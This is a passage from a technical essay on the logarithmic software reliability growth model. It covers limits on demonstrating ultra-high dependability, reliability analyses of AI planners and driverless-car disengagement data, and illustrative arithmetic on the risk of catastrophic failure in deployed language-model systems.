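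Multiplying the two effects gives K = g/(N(1 + aτ)), where g is another constant. N then cancels out of the equation for the rate of discovery:

dN/dτ = −g/(TL(1 + aτ))

If the program started with N0 faults, the number found by time τ is

N0 − N = (g/(a·TL))·ln(1 + aτ)

This is the logarithmic model's mean value function, with a equal to λ0θ and g/(a·TL) equal to 1/θ. The explanation doesn't require infinitely many faults, but with a finite number it can't hold forever. In an example from Malaiya and his colleagues, with 200 initial faults, 1/θ = 60 and λ0θ = 1, the formula has all 200 faults found by τ = 27. Shortly before then, K rises without limit, so testers would have to find each remaining fault almost instantly. The explanation can therefore apply only while a fair number of faults remain.

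They looked for changes in K in 13 data sets from the United States and Japan. K rose during testing in seven sets, fell and then rose in four, fell in one, and showed no clear trend in another. For Musa's System 1, K fell for most of the test and rose only in the last two estimates. Five of the sets came from students testing a small compiler. The calculations also assume that about 10 per cent of the faults remained at the end. If more had remained, K would have been lower at the end of testing, and some of the late increases might disappear.

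Miller's explanation and this one lead to the same curve during testing but to different expectations after release. In Miller's framework, the inputs come from the operational profile throughout, so the failure intensity at the end of testing carries over to use. If testers have instead been seeking out the remaining faults, the last phases of testing may amount to highly accelerated use, as Malaiya and his colleagues suggest. The failure intensity measured in those phases would then need correcting for testing compression.

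## The 1990s: how slowly the failure rate falls and what testing can show

Late in testing, the logarithmic model's failure intensity is close to 1/(θτ), so halving it requires doubling the total execution time. In the 1990s several researchers asked whether large programs in general improve this slowly. The answer mattered to designers of aircraft and nuclear reactors, who wanted software that would almost never fail.

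### Doubling the execution time

The formulas are shorter with c = 1/(λ0θ), which is 5 hours in the running example:

λ(τ) = 1/(θ(τ + c))

μ(τ) = (1/θ)·ln((τ + c)/c)

When execution time doubles from τ to 2τ, the expected number of further failures is

μ(2τ) − μ(τ) = (1/θ)·ln((2τ + c)/(τ + c))

For large τ, the expected number of failures between τ and 2τ is (ln 2)/θ, or about 35 in the running example. Programmers can expect about 35 failures between 1,000 and 2,000 hours, and another 35 between one million and two million hours, a period a thousand times as long.

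### The chance of a failure-free period

With c, the model's survival formula for the next s hours becomes

P(no failure in s hours) = [(τ + c)/(τ + s + c)]^(1/θ)

If s is fixed, the fraction and the probability both tend to 1 as testing continues. If s equals the testing time so far, the fraction tends to 1/2 and the probability to 2^(−1/θ).

In the running example, 2^(−1/θ) is practically zero. The program that failed eight times in 20 hours is a better illustration because its fitted θ is 0.30 and c is 2 hours. The last column uses the basic model fitted to the same eight failures.

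| Execution time so far (hours) | Next 10 hours without failure, logarithmic model | Equally long period without failure, logarithmic model | Equally long period without failure, basic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 29% | 12% | 53% |
| 200 | 85% | 10% | practically 100% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 10% | practically 100% |
| 20,000 | 99.8% | 10% | practically 100% |

A program can therefore keep failing forever and still become as reliable as its users need over any fixed period, such as a ten-hour flight. Unless θ is large, the logarithmic model rules out only a program that will probably run without failing for as long again as it has already run. For the satellite program in Nagel's experiment, with θ at about 1.1, the probability of such a run approaches 53 per cent as the program ages.

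### Failures after release

Suppose a team tests a program for T hours and users then run it for D hours, counted over all copies. If programmers go on repairing every fault that appears, and all copies receive each repair at once, the expected number of failures in use is μ(T + D) − μ(T), or

(1/θ)·ln(1 + D/(T + c))

If the team freezes the program at release, the failure intensity stays at λ(T), and the expected number is

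D·λ(T) = D/(θ(T + c))

The table applies both formulas to the running example after 1,000 hours of testing.

| Exposure after release (hours) | Expected failures, repairs continue | Expected failures, program frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 120 | 498 |
| 1,000,000 | 345 | 49,751 |

Later repairs make little difference until the exposure in use is comparable to the testing time, after which they make a very large difference. They don't help a team that can accept only one failure, because it has to test for about D/θ hours with or without them to expect no more than one. In this example, that is 50 times the planned exposure.

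Both formulas treat all failures alike, whereas a team may care only about the dangerous ones.

### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, collected some of the strictest requirements of the time. The best known, for civil aircraft, was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, although it formally excluded software faults. For a safety-critical processor on urban trains, the limit was one failure per trillion hours. Even the aircraft limit leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

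In the running example, reaching a rate of one failure per billion hours takes (1/θ)·ln(10¹⁰), or about 1,150 repairs. A large project could make that many, but reaching that rate also takes 50 billion hours of execution, or 5.7 million years on one processor.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using real data from programs that Nagel and Skrivan had debugged repeatedly. Over six stages of debugging, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 per input. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures gives a cut of 76 per cent per repair. The logarithmic model also assumes the same proportional cut at each repair, and 76 per cent corresponds to a θ of 1.4.

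Butler and Finelli's target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or 2.8 failures per million billion inputs at ten inputs per second. According to the fitted line, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach this target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the number of faults to remove ranged from 9 to 58, and the wait for the last one ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

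Butler and Finelli also considered testing a finished program without a growth model. At the target rate, a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing faster than real time helps if the program rarely receives inputs in use. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that speed would not shorten the wait.

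These figures concern what testers can demonstrate. A program may become good enough much sooner, for example if its faults run out, as may have happened with two of the programs in Nagel's second experiment. Butler and Finelli see little reason to trust a growth model at failure rates far below those at which anyone has checked it.

### Diminishing returns in Musa's System 1

Littlewood and Strigini use data from a command and control system to show the slowdown at ordinary failure rates. The failure times match those of Musa's System 1. After every tenth failure, they used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure, then divided the total execution time by this estimate.

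| Failures so far | Execution time (hours) | Estimated mean time to next failure (minutes) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 22 |
| 70 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 37 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 12.9 | 54 |
| 130 | 20.7 | 17.6 | 70 |

In the logarithmic model this ratio is approximately τλ(τ), which rises towards a limit of 1/θ. For the curve fitted to the first 98 failures, that limit is 37. The ratio in the table reached 37 by the 70th failure and kept rising, so the program improved even more slowly than that curve predicts.

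Littlewood and Strigini give the familiar explanation that large faults tend to appear first. They cite Adams's finding that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They attribute the difficulty to the scarcity of evidence and do not expect a better growth model to remove it.

Repairs add another uncertainty, because one bad repair can make a program much worse. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the last repair is to run the program for a long time without failure.

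They also calculated what such a run proves. Suppose the failure rate is constant but unknown, and the observer starts with no useful opinion about it. After t0 hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

t0/(t0 + t)

This is the survival formula of the logarithmic model with θ = 1 and c = 0, but here nobody repairs anything and only the observer's knowledge changes. After a thousand hours without failure, there is an even chance of another thousand. Unless the observer already had strong grounds for confidence, it takes a billion hours of successful testing to establish an even chance of a billion more without failure.

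### A limit for any finite number of faults

All the growth calculations above depend on a fitted curve. In 1996 Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the safety consultancy Adelard, found a limit that needs only the number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, make the same assumptions as Miller about fault rates and repairs. After t hours, the average contribution of a fault with a constant rate r is therefore

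r·exp(−rt)

A fault with a high rate has almost certainly gone by then, while one with a very low rate contributes little even if it remains. The worst rate lies in between. Setting the slope with respect to r to zero gives

exp(−rt)·(1 − rt) = 0

so the worst rate is r = 1/t, and the contribution is then 1/(e·t), where e is 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this at time t, whatever its rate. For N faults, therefore,

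λ(t) ≤ N/(e·t)

A program that starts with 100 faults has an average intensity of at most 0.037 failures per hour after 1,000 hours of use. The limit applies to the average over possible testing histories, so an individual program can exceed it.

The program reaches the limit only if all its faults have the same rate and t is the reciprocal of that rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults are spread evenly over five tenfold bands, the actual intensity is lower than the limit by a factor of 4.2. The running example has nearly the same pattern and gives a similar factor. With about 580 faults, its intensity after 1,000 hours is 0.050 per hour, and the limit is 0.21 per hour.

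The same assumptions limit the chance of a failure in a further period as long as the testing so far. A fault with failure rate r survives t hours of testing with probability x = exp(−rt). The chance that it survives the testing and then causes a failure in the next t hours is x(1 − x), which is never more than 1/4. With N faults, the chance of no failure in those hours is therefore at least (3/4)^N, or 75 per cent for one fault and 6 per cent for ten. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* develops a worst-case survival probability of this kind for a further period of any length.

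A team can apply the limit on the day of release if it can estimate N, for instance from the size of the program. Bishop and Bloomfield also argue that the limit still applies when some of its assumptions fail. If a repair introduces a new fault, the time for that fault is counted from the repair, which makes little difference in the long run. If programmers need d failures to diagnose each fault, the limit rises by a factor of d. When users start using a new part of the program, the failure rate can jump, but it should return below the limit once they have used every part for long enough.

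For System 1, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed 200 faults, about one and a half times the number known. The ratio of execution time to mean time between failures should then stay below 200/e, or about 74. Littlewood and Strigini's estimate of this ratio had reached 70 by the 130th failure. At some earlier points the program failed more often than the limit allows, which Bishop and Bloomfield attribute to changing inputs. In a Brazilian-designed telephone switch, the mean time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum the limit guarantees. Bishop and Bloomfield later offered a tighter limit for log-normally distributed fault rates in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

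The limit, N/(e·t), doesn't make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate. Even for a program with one fault, it falls to one failure per billion hours only after 370 million hours.

### Why large systems improve slowly

Robert Brady, who ran a software company, worked on the same question with the computer scientist Ross Anderson and the physicist Robin Ball. They had most of their results by 1996, and published them as a technical report in 1999 after a referee pointed out the overlap with Bishop and Bloomfield. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, borrow their mathematics from thermodynamics, but a simple count gives their first result. Suppose the failure rate never rises and each failure removes one fault. Over t hours the rate has then always been at least its present value λ(t), so testers should have found at least t·λ(t) faults. They can't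 have found more than N, so

λ(t) ≤ N/t

This limit is e times as high as Bishop and Bloomfield's, but it doesn't require each fault to have a constant rate.

Brady and colleagues then argue that in a large system λ(t) is close to k/t over a wide range of times, where k is a constant. That would make the late behaviour of the logarithmic model, with k = 1/θ, a general law of large programs. This step is weaker because the basic model also meets their starting assumptions, yet its failure rate falls exponentially. The argument therefore needs the additional fact that faults are spread over many orders of magnitude.

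They take that fact from Adams's measurements at IBM, which they interpret differently from Adams. In their interpretation, the number of faults with rate r is proportional to 1/r^1.5 at higher rates (α = −0.5 in Miller's family) and to 1/r at lower ones (α = 0). If they are right, the logarithmic model is too optimistic about such products early in testing but describes their later improvement well.

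Brady and colleagues conclude that reaching a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours takes at least 10,000 hours of testing. This holds when k is at least 1, which means θ is at most 1. With the θ of 1.4 that Butler and Finelli fitted, about 7,000 hours would be enough.

Their "Murphy's law" is a theorem that testing removes the smallest number of faults consistent with the tests the program has passed. Faults outside the area testers concentrate on remain in the program. This fits Brady's experience that a new tester quickly finds important faults in a program that another tester has finished testing. The theorem also implies that rarely used code matters as much as frequently used code. A fault in a component that runs in one test out of a hundred causes failures less often, but testing has removed fewer of that component's faults, and in the k/t range the two effects cancel.

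### Which results depend on the logarithmic model

The logarithmic model predicts a constant 35 failures per doubling, a chance of surviving an equally long period that levels off at 2^(−1/θ), and the certainty of another failure. With a finite number of faults and perfect repairs, all three predictions eventually become false. The failure rate falls exponentially once only the smallest faults remain, and the chance of surviving an equally long period rises to 1.

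Bishop and Bloomfield's limit holds for any finite set of faults that meets their assumptions, whether or not the failure curve is logarithmic. The calculation for a long run without failure doesn't use a growth model. Ordinary testing therefore can't demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours, regardless of which curve Musa and Okumoto chose.

### What other evidence can add

Testing can show that software meets a modest reliability target. Suppose a reactor protection system must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. About 46,000 simulated demands without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that it meets this target, and at one minute per demand they take 32 days. For a target of one in a billion, the same calculation gives almost 9,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reported that draft guidance for the British nuclear industry never let designers assume better than one failure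 in 10,000 demands from safety-critical software. Designers who need greater reliability have to add separate safety mechanisms.

Such calculations depend on what the assessor believes beforehand. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99 per cent sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor initially treats every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 successful demands are enough. A more cautious assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three ranges, and assumes the worst within those ranges. This assessor needs between 39,000 and 47,000 successes, even though the stated figures agree with the first assessor's beliefs. One failure raises the requirement to 9,229 demands for the first assessor and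 to between 52,000 and 63,000 for the second. For some choices of the ranges, no number of successes is enough if the program fails once.

Allowing for the possibility that the program has no faults changes the result more. Suppose an assessor gives this an even chance and otherwise expects one failure per 1,000 hours. A run of 5,000 hours without failure is about 150 times as likely if there are no faults, so it raises the probability that there are none from 50 to 99.3 per cent. If the alternative is a fault that causes one failure per million hours, the same run raises it only to 50.1 per cent. Even then, the program has at least an even chance of never failing, whereas the logarithmic model implies that it will eventually fail.

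Such a belief can come from a proof, but a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. It can also come from the development method's record of success. If the method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure next time is still 1 in 12, so Littlewood and Strigini consider this kind of evidence too weak for the strictest targets.

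Redundancy is hard to assess because some demands are harder than others, and redundant programs are all more likely to fail on those. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, they will therefore fail together more often than the once in a million expected from independent failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

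Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. One channel is complex and sometimes fails. The other is so simple that it may be perfect, and either can shut the system down safely. The system can fail only if the first channel fails on that demand and the second is imperfect. Whether the second channel has any fault at all does not vary with the demand, so for known values the probability of system failure is at most

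P(first channel fails) × P(second channel is imperfect)

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where the main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system worked alongside it. If the simple system has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, multiplying that by the main system's one in 1,000 gives one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for mistakes common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement, and suggest one in 100,000 for that too. The total is then one in 50,000, which is far better than the main system alone, but no proof about the simple system can bring the total below the common term.

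In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier article and stood by its main message. They objected to readers attributing to them a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, because what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the checking program recognised every failure. But requirements had risen faster than the capacity to test. Designers of a proposed British reactor wanted a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement at Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

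## AI programs and driverless cars, 1993 to 2026

In the logarithmic model, the failure intensity tends to zero because programmers can repair any fault, however small, once it has caused a failure. AI programs can also fail in ways that no repair prevents. Bastani and Chen (1990) argued in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs* that engineers therefore have to modify conventional reliability models before applying them to AI.

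### Failures that come from the method

Many AI programs use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually find a good answer quickly but sometimes find a bad one. A route planner may apply its rule correctly and still choose a poor route, in which case the code contains no mistake to correct. Bastani and Chen call such a limitation an intrinsic fault.

Chen, Bastani and Ta-Wei Tsao added intrinsic faults to the logarithmic model in *A Software Reliability Model for Artificial Intelligence Programs* (1993), using robot path planning as an example. In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (1995), they applied a modified logarithmic model to a vehicle that must reach a target while avoiding radar.

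In the 1995 version, exposure is a number of missions instead of hours, and the chance of failure on a mission has three parts. After i test missions it is

λ0/(1 + λ0θi) + h + d

The first part is the failure intensity of the logarithmic model, with missions in place of execution time. It covers ordinary bugs, which programmers repair as they find them. The constant h is the chance that a heuristic causes a failure, and d is the chance of missing a deadline. Neither falls during testing, because debugging does not remove its cause, though a faster computer would lower d but not h. If a test produces heuristic failures on missions 2, 8 and 25, the estimate of h is 3/25, or 0.12 per mission.

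A vehicle may complete its mission despite a slightly risky route, so Chen and colleagues give each heuristic failure a level between 0 and 1 and treat the system as having failed only once the levels add up to more than 1. For the vehicle, the level is the probability that radar detects it on the chosen route. If a planner has one heuristic failure per 100 missions, each with a level of 0.1, the total passes 1 at the 11th failure, after about 1,100 missions.

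A simulation ran 10,000 missions with each of two planning methods. In each mission, a vehicle had two minutes to plan a route past three radars and drive it. The first method, A*, looks for the best complete route before the vehicle moves, and sometimes takes too long. The second, RTA*, plans one step at a time while the vehicle is moving. It misses fewer deadlines but chooses riskier routes.

RTA* was more reliable for up to about 2,600 missions, and A* was more reliable after that. At that point, the chance of having avoided a system failure was about 80 per cent with either method. Missed deadlines reduce a planner's reliability from the first mission, but heuristic failures do little harm until their levels have added up. Chen and colleagues concluded that neither method would be good enough for a vehicle that has to operate indefinitely, because heuristic faults would eventually make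 it fail.

The crossing point depends on how failure is defined. The simulation also compares two planners, not two growth models, so it provides no evidence that the logarithmic curve describes the repair of ordinary bugs in AI programs better than another curve.

### What a constant does to the logarithmic curve

Let c be the rate of failures that no repair prevents, like the floor in the variant of Moranda's geometric model. Adding it to the failure intensity gives

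λ(τ) = λ0/(1 + λ0θτ) + c

μ(τ) = (1/θ)·ln(1 + λ0θτ) + cτ

The logarithm grows more and more slowly, while cτ grows in proportion to execution time, so cτ eventually exceeds the logarithmic term however small c is. The table shows the running example (λ0 = 10 per hour, θ = 0.02) with a c of 0.01 failures per hour added.

| Execution time (hours) | Expected failures from repairable faults | Expected failures that no repair prevents | Total failure intensity (per hour) |
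| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 152 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 10 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 380 | 100 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 495 | 1,000 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 610 | 10,000 | 0.01005 |

With the constant, the last tenfold increase in execution time adds more than 9,000 failures instead of about 115. After about 5,000 hours, programmers cannot prevent most new failures.

The constant c also changes how long a team has to test. To reach an objective of 0.02 failures per hour, the team must reduce the repairable part to 0.01. This takes 4,995 hours, compared with 2,495 if c were zero. The team cannot reach an objective of 0.01 or less, however long it tests.

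The total number of failures is a poor guide to whether c exists. At 1,000 hours, c adds 10 expected failures to 265, but the count varies by about 16 through chance alone. An engineer who can sort failures by cause can estimate c much better. Ten unpreventable failures in 1,000 hours give an estimate of 0.01 per hour, with a 95 per cent range from about 0.005 to 0.018. Chen and colleagues also need to sort failures this way, since they estimate each part of their formula from its own list of failures.

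The constant c applies only while the program uses the same method. A team that replaces a heuristic with a better one may lower c, but it then has a different program with new bugs.

### Waymo's disengagements

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers often respond to a failure by retraining the program on more examples, because they can't point to a faulty line of code. Driverless cars depend on machine learning to recognise their surroundings, and the records of their failures on public roads are some of the few open records of AI reliability.

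California requires companies that test driverless cars with a safety driver to report every disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode and the driver takes over. The car may request this after detecting a problem, or the driver may choose to do it. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring exposure by miles driven for cars and by the number of calls to the algorithm for many other AI applications.

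In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues knew of only one growth model designed for machine-learning software, a modified version of the logarithmic model. They applied eight general growth models, rather than relying on a single one, to 528 disengagements that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had reported over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used every model to predict the median distance to the next one.

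The Goel–Okumoto model predicted longer distances than the others, and two of Littlewood's models predicted shorter ones. The u-plots, which compare predicted probabilities with outcomes, showed that most of the models were biased and that the logarithmic model was the best calibrated. Recalibration removed most of the bias from the other models but made the logarithmic model slightly too pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, the recalibrated logarithmic model and three others predicted about equally well, and better than Goel–Okumoto.

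Under these models, the median distance to the next disengagement is about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the rate were constant, the average distance would be about 10,000 to 11,500 miles.

The logarithmic model's good result may partly reflect how the data were prepared. Waymo's reports gave only monthly totals, but the software needed the distance between successive disengagements. Zhao and colleagues therefore placed the disengagements at random points within each month, and repeated this to check whether the placement affected the results. Random placement makes the disengagements within a month follow a Poisson process. This may have favoured Poisson models over the Littlewood–Verrall model, which allows for more irregular gaps.

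As Zhao's group explained in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, so a falling rate also doesn't show that a car is becoming safer. A driver may come to trust a car that rarely fails, pay less attention, and not take over when it matters. A company judged by the rate also has an incentive to improve it instead of safety.

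Even a growth model applied to crashes could not show that a car meets a strict safety requirement. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model's good past predictions cannot give high confidence in its prediction after the latest change, which is the one that matters. If an update makes the car much worse, the model will keep predicting the old trend until the next failure. They recommend growth models for planning tests.

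Zhao and colleagues use a different method for fatal crashes, which assumes a constant rate. According to a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, 275 million miles without a fatality would give 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues calculated how the required mileage changes if an assessor already has some confidence in the design. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the cars are 100 times as safe as human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

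The first assessor needs fewer miles because odds of 9 to 1 have to rise only to 19 to 1. The test result therefore has to be just over twice as probable for cars that meet the target as for cars that do not. Zhao and colleagues assume the worst case, in which cars that miss the target are only slightly more dangerous than human drivers and therefore hard to distinguish from safe cars. The strong initial confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as proofs about a simple backup system that can stop the car.

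### Four companies and four curves

From December 2017, companies had to report the exact date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used two years of these reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, which contain 479 disengagements in almost 4.3 million miles. The cleaned records are now in the public repository that *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes.

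Hong and his colleagues used the logarithmic curve in an unusual way. They calculated the expected number of disengagements for a car on day t as

r(t) × x

where x is the distance the car drives that day, in thousands of miles, and r(t) is the fleet's disengagement rate per thousand miles. The rate r(t) follows the logarithmic curve, but t is calendar time, which Musa had abandoned, so the rate falls even if every car stays parked. That may still suit a company like Waymo, which also tested in other states, because calendar time can partly stand in for driving and development that the California reports leave out.

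They compared the logarithmic curve with the Gompertz and Weibull curves, which both have a ceiling, and with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly. They scored each curve by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is −2 times the logarithm of the likelihood, plus 2 for each estimated parameter. A lower score is better, and differences of less than about 2 mean little.

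| Company | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Logarithmic | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2769.78 | 2769.70 | 2770.60 | 2756.21 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 2051.27 | 2047.42 | 2048.28 | 2046.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 499.79 | 504.56 | 498.73 | 479.73 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 687.69 | 689.55 | 689.38 | 688.78 |

For Waymo, the logarithmic and Gompertz curves are practically tied, even with more than 200 disengagements over 2.7 million miles. The data are 2.8 times as probable under the Gompertz curve, but it has three parameters instead of two, and the penalty for the extra one cancels this advantage. According to the fitted Gompertz curve, a car driving 1,000 miles a day would have about 60 disengagements in the first two years and only about 26 more after that, however long it drove, whereas under the logarithmic curve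 the number would grow without limit.

The logarithmic curve has the best score only for Zoox, and this is not evidence for the model. The Zoox record shows no growth, so the best fit has θ = 0 and the curve becomes a constant rate of 0.59 disengagements per thousand miles. All three simple curves fit the data about equally well, and the logarithmic one scores best because it has one parameter fewer. A constant rate needs only one parameter and would have scored 685.69, better than all four curves.

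The logarithmic curve fits Cruise's data clearly worse than the Gompertz curve, and none of the simple curves fits Pony AI's data well. All of Pony AI's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day, which made the initial rate extremely high. Much of the company's apparent improvement, from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.1, therefore depends on data from very little driving.

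The spline scores much better than the simple curves for Waymo and Pony AI, which suggests that their disengagement rates did not fall smoothly. For Waymo, however, all three simple curves stay within the 95 per cent band around the spline, so Hong and colleagues consider them adequate. They conclude that reliability improved overall during the two years.

### Waymo's trend reconsidered

Yili Hong returned to the same data five years later with two other statisticians. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) totaled each company's monthly disengagements and estimated how fast the rate per mile was changing. They assumed that the rate changes by a constant percentage each month, which gives an exponential curve like the basic model's. Their analysis therefore tests whether reliability grew, but not whether the growth was logarithmic.

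The analysis also checks whether the monthly counts have a variance equal to their mean, as a Poisson process requires. For Waymo and Pony AI the variance is much larger, so the analysis widens the margins of error to account for this.

| Company | Variance compared with Poisson | Estimated monthly change in rate | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 2.0 times | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
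| Cruise | 1.1 times | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 3.0 times | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 1.1 times | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved, while Zoox again showed no trend. Waymo's rate may have fallen or stayed the same, and Pan and colleagues say the honest response is to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. They suggest the extra variation could come from bad months, changes in the fleet or a different mix of routes. Any of these would also violate the logarithmic model's assumption that the operational profile stays the same.

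### Software that keeps changing

Musa's programs changed mainly through repairs, but many AI services constantly gain new features. Keun Soo Yim's *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* examines seven years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. Developers may update such services weekly or even daily, and each update can introduce defects as well as remove them.

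Yim fitted 56 standard probability distributions to the outage counts. The two that fitted the totals best both have two parameters, and Yim concludes that models with only one are too simple, because defects arrive and disappear at different rates. Yim did not fit the logarithmic model, which also has two parameters, so the result doesn't rule it out, but neither of its parameters, λ0 and θ, represents the arrival of new defects.

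A steady supply of new faults has the same long-run effect as failures that no repair prevents. Suppose updates add one fault per 100 hours of execution, and programmers remove each fault after its first failure. Failures will then eventually occur once per 100 hours. This rate equals the constant c of 0.01 per hour in the earlier table, but the team can lower it by making fewer changes or checking them better before release.

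The reliability record of an AI service can mostly reflect ordinary operating problems rather than machine learning itself. Yim attributes about 3 per cent of the outages in the last three years of data to machine learning, compared with 19 per cent to experiments, 11 per cent to data and 9 per cent to migrations. More than half had none of the eight causes that Yim considered, so machine learning's true share may be higher.

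Yim then forecast the monthly totals directly, without a growth model. Over six years, a large forecasting model trained on many other time series had the smallest errors. In the last two years, when the counts varied less, a simple average of recent months, which does not model faults or repairs, did better.

Pan and colleagues keep reliability growth models but redefine repair to include retraining, a new policy, or a stricter control on what a system may do. Engineers should record each version of the system and compare failure rates before and after every change.

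Retraining differs from the repairs Musa and Okumoto had in mind. When a programmer corrects one line of code, most other faults remain. Retraining can alter a system's response to any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly. Pan and colleagues note that when an AI system updates itself, the change can damage its existing abilities. The failure rate may still fall on average, but there is less reason to expect each repair to lower it by the same fraction.

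They also hold that evidence for a system's reliability is no longer valid once its AI model, data or tools change, and that engineers must then retest the affected parts. This conflicts with how growth models work. The logarithmic model combines failures from every earlier version into one curve, so its estimate for the current version comes mostly from versions that no longer exist. Discarding the old evidence would leave the logarithmic model with almost no data, but, as Zhao and colleagues warned, counting it in full can let a harmful update go unnoticed.

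New evidence builds up faster when failures are more common. In the two years of California data, Waymo's cars drove about 113,000 miles and had about nine disengagements a month. If an update left the rate unchanged and the counts followed a Poisson distribution, the chance of 16 or more disengagements in a month would be about 3 per cent. If the update doubled the rate, the chance would be about three in four. One month of driving would therefore usually reveal the doubling, although Waymo's counts varied more than this calculation assumes. For failures a thousand times rarer, the same check would take a thousand months.

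## What the model implies for declaring today's AI systems safe

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write answers. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running code or sending messages. Suppose a developer tests such a system until failures are rare and then releases it, and users together run it for 1,000 times as long as the testers did. With the θ of 0.02 from the running example, the logarithmic model would predict about 345 further failures if programmers repaired the fault behind each one, and about 50,000 if they left the system unchanged.

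Most of these failures might do little harm, but suppose one in 1,000 is catastrophic. With repairs, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.345, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.345), or about 29 per cent. In the frozen system the expected number is 50, so a catastrophe is practically certain.

This is illustrative arithmetic, and none of its inputs comes from measurements of an AI system. It assumes that:

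- The logarithmic curve holds throughout the period of use, and testing has lasted long enough for the failure intensity to be close to 1/(θτ).
- Testers and users give the system the same mixture of inputs.
- The developer notices every failure, and each repair reaches all copies at once.
- Every failure has the same chance of being catastrophic, independently of the others.

Let R be the amount of use after release divided by the amount of testing, and q the catastrophic share of failures. With repairs, the chance of no catastrophe is

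(1 + R)^(−q/θ)

Halving the catastrophic share therefore helps as much as doubling θ. The table keeps R at 1,000 and varies the other two.

| θ | Further failures, with repairs | Chance of a catastrophe if 1 failure in 100 is catastrophic | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 1,382 | practically 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 0.02 | 345 | 97% | 29% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 50% | 6.7% | 0.7% |

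More testing reduces the risk slowly. To cut the risk from 29 per cent to 1 per cent, the developer would have to test the system for about four and a half times as long as users will run it.

The speed of repair also matters, because half of the 345 failures come in the first 3 per cent of the use. If users reach ten times the testing exposure before the first repair, they will have had about 500 failures instead of 120, and the chance of a catastrophe in that period rises from 11 to 39 per cent.

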